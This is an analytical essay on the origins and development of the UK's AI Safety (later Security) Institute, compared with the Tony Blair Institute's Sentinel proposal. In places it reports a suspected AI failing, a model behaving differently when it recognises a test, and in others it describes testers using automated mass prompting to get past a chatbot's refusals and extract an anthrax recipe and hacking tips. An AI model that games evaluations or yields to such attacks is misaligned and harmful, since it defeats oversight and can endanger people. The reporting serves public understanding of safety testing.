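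The end of the AI Council fits the report's timetable best. Blair and Hague called for its dissolution on 13 June, and the council last met on 21 June, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page. DIGIT, a technology news site, dated the public notice to 7 July. But ministers had already announced a review of the council's role in March. *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (Scully, 2023), a minister's written answer to Parliament, said the council closed because its members' fixed terms, of up to three years, had ended. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who lost her official role when the council closed, told a parliamentary committee that it had ended "in May or June", and a decision in May would have come before the report.

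The council's replacement also differed from the one Blair and Hague wanted. They had asked ministers to give priority to advice from leading global technology companies. DSIT instead set up a wider group of experts and invited the old council's members to join it.

### Who gets the credit

In the report, Blair and Hague approved of the Taskforce's creation and described the Vaccine Taskforce as its inspiration, without claiming the idea as theirs. Chloe Smith praised the report at Chatham House, but this is weak evidence of influence because TBI had helped to organise the event. Hogarth cited Sunak's mandate when he explained to the Lords where his task had come from. Mian gave MPs policy reasons for why the institute was needed and cited no outside report.

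The press accounts mainly credit the Downing Street meeting. The New York Times reported that the institute "originated" there, and quoted Sunak recalling that the pace of AI development "was surprising even to them". Sunak is proud of the institute and has an obvious interest in an account that places its origin in his own cabinet room. TIME relied partly on unnamed people who knew about the meeting, some of whom may have had a similar interest. Neither outlet's account of these events mentions TBI.

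Ministers had funded the Taskforce a month before the meeting, so the meeting cannot explain why the Taskforce existed. The meeting better explains the access deal and the shift to safety, which both became public within three weeks.

Ritchie and colleagues, in their history for the Centre for the Governance of AI, described a slower change. They started with the release of ChatGPT, then covered the open letters of March and May, warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and criticism of the white paper in both houses of Parliament. They also noted that in 2018 a Lords committee had suggested an international summit, five years before Sunak announced one. Their account of 2023 does not mention the TBI report either. They had no obvious reason to leave it out, since Blair and Hague had cited the centre's work approvingly.

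Two less famous people, Clifford and Rajkumar, have good claims to some of the credit. At the April launch, the UK government announced that Clifford would advise Sunak and the technology secretary on developing the Taskforce until it had a chair. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on AI safety, and although he was praising a colleague, he was in a good position to know.

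Clifford chaired ARIA, which Phillips had helped to set up, so some of Phillips's ideas about how to run a technical body may have reached the Taskforce through him. The Taskforce's two progress reports name many recruits and advisers, but none of the report's four authors.

TBI's best claim to have influenced the Taskforce's creation probably rests on the February report, which praised the Vaccine Taskforce and called for public AI research. Within about ten weeks, ministers were funding a body modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce to build sovereign capability. But the AI Council had asked for national capability two months before Blair and Hague did, and the vaccine programme was a famous success that any minister might have wanted to copy.

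The report's influence on the government's arguments is harder to rule out. Mian told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that companies might rush their products to market, and that the case for publicly funded research was very strong because the science of evaluation was so young. Blair and Hague had made much the same case for Sentinel. But officials could have reached it without them, because Mian presented it as the usual argument for funding a new science, and the meeting in May had given Sunak plenty of reason to worry about the companies.

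The report may also have given Sunak political cover, though he had little need of it on this issue. Blair and Hague came from opposite parties and backed public AI expertise the day after Sunak had promised it, which could have protected the Taskforce if Labour had wanted to attack it as a waste of money. But Labour wanted the government to do more about AI safety. After the summit, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules for AI companies, as Ritchie and colleagues recorded.

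## How the AI Safety Institute differed from Sentinel

On 2 November 2023, ministers turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and kept its researchers, chair and advisory board. DSIT kept the Taskforce's original job of finding uses for AI in public services and building British capabilities, so the institute inherited only the safety work.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its tests would assess whether a model helps people commit cybercrime or make weapons, whether it harms society through bias or manipulation, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it could escape human control.

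Ministers said the institute would not regulate AI, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. They hoped its tests would give governments and companies early warning of the worst risks.

They also gave a better reason for a state body than most in the June report. Some tests require secret knowledge (about weapons, for example) that a charity or university could not hold.

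| Feature | Sentinel (June 2023 proposal) | AISI (from November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Test, understand and control frontier models | Test frontier models, research safety, share information |
| Tie to regulation | Advise a new British regulator; become the international one within five years | Advise only |
| Legal form | Separate body with its own law, like ARIA | Unit inside central government |
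| Money | No set budget; about £1 billion a year as a reference | About £50 million a year at first |
| Leadership | Technical expert, such as the head of a company's AI laboratory | Investor as chair; researchers in senior technical posts |
| Access to models | Voluntary pledges, then legal duties | Voluntary agreements, without model weights |
| International design | One laboratory that allies could join | One national institute among several |
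| Alternative kinds of AI | A main objective | One possible research topic |

### An adviser without a regulator

The Tony Blair Institute had wanted Britain to regulate AI relatively lightly, through a technically skilled regulator that worked closely with Sentinel. Ministers did not create that regulator. They left regulation to the existing regulators, as the March white paper had planned, and AISI would inform their work.

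Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That September, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cited media reports that the planned AI bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day.

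TBI wanted a law to guarantee AISI's independence. It warned that an earlier government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was supposed to become independent but never did, and became less effective as a result. But TBI insisted that AISI should not become a regulator, because companies might stop trusting it. Fifteen months earlier, TBI had wanted Sentinel to grow into an international regulator. The 2024 position is clearer, though it leaves open who would enforce any rules. TBI thought a new regulator might eventually be necessary and acknowledged disagreement about when to create one.

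The bill had not reached Parliament by January 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026) that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could change this. Muncaster reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (October 2026) that ministers planned "tweaks to legislation" to deal with AI security threats. Their Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services and data centres, but it does not include the promised binding rules for AI developers.

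### The request for model weights

When Sunak announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, nobody had settled the technical details. According to TIME, officials did not know whether they would get the model weights or whether the models would run on secure government computers. The companies might instead send a link to a model on their own machines, where their staff could watch the tests.

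Over the following weeks, the government asked the companies for their models' weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions protecting them from theft. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request, deciding that it was more important to keep the companies friendly, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake to ask.

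Some researchers worried that if a company could see AISI's tests, it could adjust its model to pass them while hiding unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log the tests on their servers or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to put classified information into the models. The companies control the servers, so AISI presumably has to trust them not to log the tests.

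Testing models for knowledge of weapons was one of the main reasons for having a state body, but the ban on classified information made this harder. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead. He argued that if a model can design advanced experiments on a harmless virus, it can do the same for a dangerous one.

Testing a model on a harmless virus as a substitute for a deadly one measures its skill but not its safeguards, because the model may help with the harmless virus but refuse to discuss the deadly one. The test could also overstate the danger if the developer had removed material on deadly viruses from the training data. AISI's staff can still use what they know from classified work to choose good substitutes and judge the answers.

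By January 2025, AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people who knew about the Gemini test told TIME that it found no significant new risks.

### What the tests can and cannot show

Testing a model through an interface can prove that its safeguards fail. In May 2026, The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said that companies try to fix such faults and report back.

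A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because the model may be safe or the testers may not have found the right prompt. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluations was too weak to rule out all risks, and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only happen inside the companies. With access to the weights, researchers could retrain a model to remove its refusals and see what it can do without them. They could also search its internal workings for signs of deception.

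In January 2025, AISI had neither the expertise nor the infrastructure for that work on frontier models, so access to the weights might not have helped much. Irving said AISI would ask for them again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI studies this problem, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how developers trained the leading models, which must make the behaviour harder to explain. Outsiders know even less, because AISI often keeps its results private, and does not say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

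### The four red lines

With AISI, ministers crossed at least two of the four red lines that Blair and Hague had drawn for Sentinel.

AISI inherited the Taskforce's £100 million for 2023–24 and 2024–25, about £50 million a year. It also inherited a promise of similar funding until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. In September 2024, TBI put the total to the end of the decade at £400 million. In May 2026, The New York Times reported £360 million without saying which years that covered.

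If both totals cover the seven financial years from 2023–24 to 2029–30, they average £57 million and £51 million a year, close to the original rate. If the £360 million covered only the three years to March 2026, the average would be £120 million a year. Either way, AISI had about 5 to 12 per cent of the £1 billion a year that Blair and Hague used as a reference. AISI also had priority access to public supercomputers, so the cash figures somewhat understate its resources.

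AISI may get more money. The government said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that the latest Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not say how much AISI would get.

AISI's record is good evidence against the June report's view that a laboratory too small to matter globally was not worth funding. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it is much bigger than its American counterpart, which will receive about $10 million this year. But AISI costs less than Sentinel would have partly because its work is more limited. It does not study the weights of frontier models, and Irving said that greater confidence in the tests would require far more resources.

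AISI never got a law like ARIA's, but it kept recruiting well, as the Taskforce had. By May 2026, it had about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. Ministers therefore crossed the red line on legal freedom without much harm to recruitment. However, AISI lacks protection from political change, because ministers can reorganise it without asking Parliament.

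Ministers also ignored the advice to put a technical expert in charge. Hogarth is an investor, and Ollie Ilott, one of the founding directors, came from Downing Street. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, fit the advice better because he had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. By November 2026, the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Researchers such as Irving and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, held the senior technical posts.

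Under this arrangement, AISI did not need to hire its head from a company it tested, but some conflicts of interest remained. The holdings Hogarth gave up included an early stake in Anthropic.

Information security is the hardest red line to judge from outside. AISI has staff with intelligence backgrounds, keeps much of its research private and does not put classified material into companies' models. It also avoided much of the risk of leaking a dangerous model, because the companies never gave it their models' weights.

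### One laboratory or many

Other governments copied AISI instead of joining one shared laboratory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. The New York Times' list includes France, Japan, India and China, which Sentinel would have left out. Several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and the British and American institutes have tested models together.

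Separate institutes are easier to start because each government pays for its own and keeps its own secrets. But they have to compete for the same small pool of experts.

Separate national institutes also have less bargaining power. Blair and Hague had suggested that Sentinel's members could refuse to take unevaluated models. A company might ignore one small country that did this, but a large group of buyers would be harder to ignore. The institutes could still agree on such a rule, but their governments would have to negotiate it.

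The closest equivalent to Sentinel's pooled knowledge is a report on the state of the science that countries at the 2023 summit agreed to produce. Bengio chaired its writing group, and AISI housed the secretariat. The report summarises existing research, so it doesn't give other countries access to unreleased models.

### Alternative kinds of AI and the Turing Institute

AISI largely dropped Sentinel's aim of finding safer alternatives to language models. Ministers left room in the founding paper for "novel approaches to safer AI systems" that others had neglected. But their examples, such as studying artificial training data and proposing good practice for developers, would mostly improve existing kinds of AI.

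Sentinel would have combined basic AI research with testing, but the UK government later announced a laboratory for basic research that is separate from AISI. The Fundamental AI Research Laboratory comes under the AI strategy of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. An official at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of the funder, said the laboratory would support "bold, high-reward ideas". Those could include new kinds of algorithm.

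Ministers did not close the Alan Turing Institute's AI work to pay for AISI. In AISI's founding paper, they named the Turing among the organisations whose research would inform AISI's tests of social harm. The Turing was still operating in 2026, despite the critical reviews.

### From safety to security

In February 2025, the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's original remit had included bias, as had the Taskforce's demonstrations at the 2023 summit. Five months before the change, TBI had warned against defining AISI's role only in terms of national security.

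By May 2026, AISI was concentrating on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The work on manipulation kept some social research in the programme. In 2025, AISI published a study finding that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

AISI's access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 was probably its biggest success. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and The New York Times reported that security experts cited them widely.

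AISI lost some of that access within months. In June, President Donald Trump put export controls on two newer Anthropic models for three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence wrote in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that this cut AISI off from the models.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. By then, both companies had launched further models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

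The White House later reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

### Closer to the prime minister

AISI also moved within government in 2026. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, created a new AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, dated 24 July, confirms the appointment and says that AISI will move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The new taskforce's main job is to spread AI through public services and the economy, much like that of the first version of the 2023 taskforce. Coleman and Lawrence wrote that Ilott would run the new taskforce.

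They also wrote that Burnham had disbanded DSIT. The July announcement does not mention this, but later government pages support the claim. Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), carries the name of a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists AISI among its publishers, along with another department with "Digital" in its title. AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT on 30 November, when AISI published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) from its two directors.

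The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, as Blair and Hague had wanted for the Taskforce, but did not give it the legal independence they had wanted for Sentinel. In November, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. This work on standards is closer to Sentinel's role as the "brain" of an international regulator than anything in AISI's 2023 remit, although no such regulator exists.

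### Was voluntary access a good bargain?

The voluntary approach let AISI start testing companies' unreleased models within about a year of its launch, whereas the law Labour promised in 2024 had still not given it any powers more than two years later. Its advisory status probably helped, because companies knew it could not block their products.

Critics can reply that AISI cannot risk upsetting the companies it tests. Irving partly conceded this when he told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with them, which he said was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". The government also has reason not to antagonise the companies, because it wants them to invest in Britain.

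There is little sign that this has softened AISI's public findings. In joint tests with its American counterpart, AISI found that users could "routinely" get around a Claude model's safeguards. AISI's directors told Burnham in their November letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But AISI keeps many of its results private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is equally frank about everything it finds.

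A legal right to test models would help if a company refused to cooperate, but it would have helped much less in September 2026, when the obstacle was the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and would probably have obeyed the American one. Britain could still ban the sale of untested models, but it would then have to do without the best AI whenever the United States delayed the tests. For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations.
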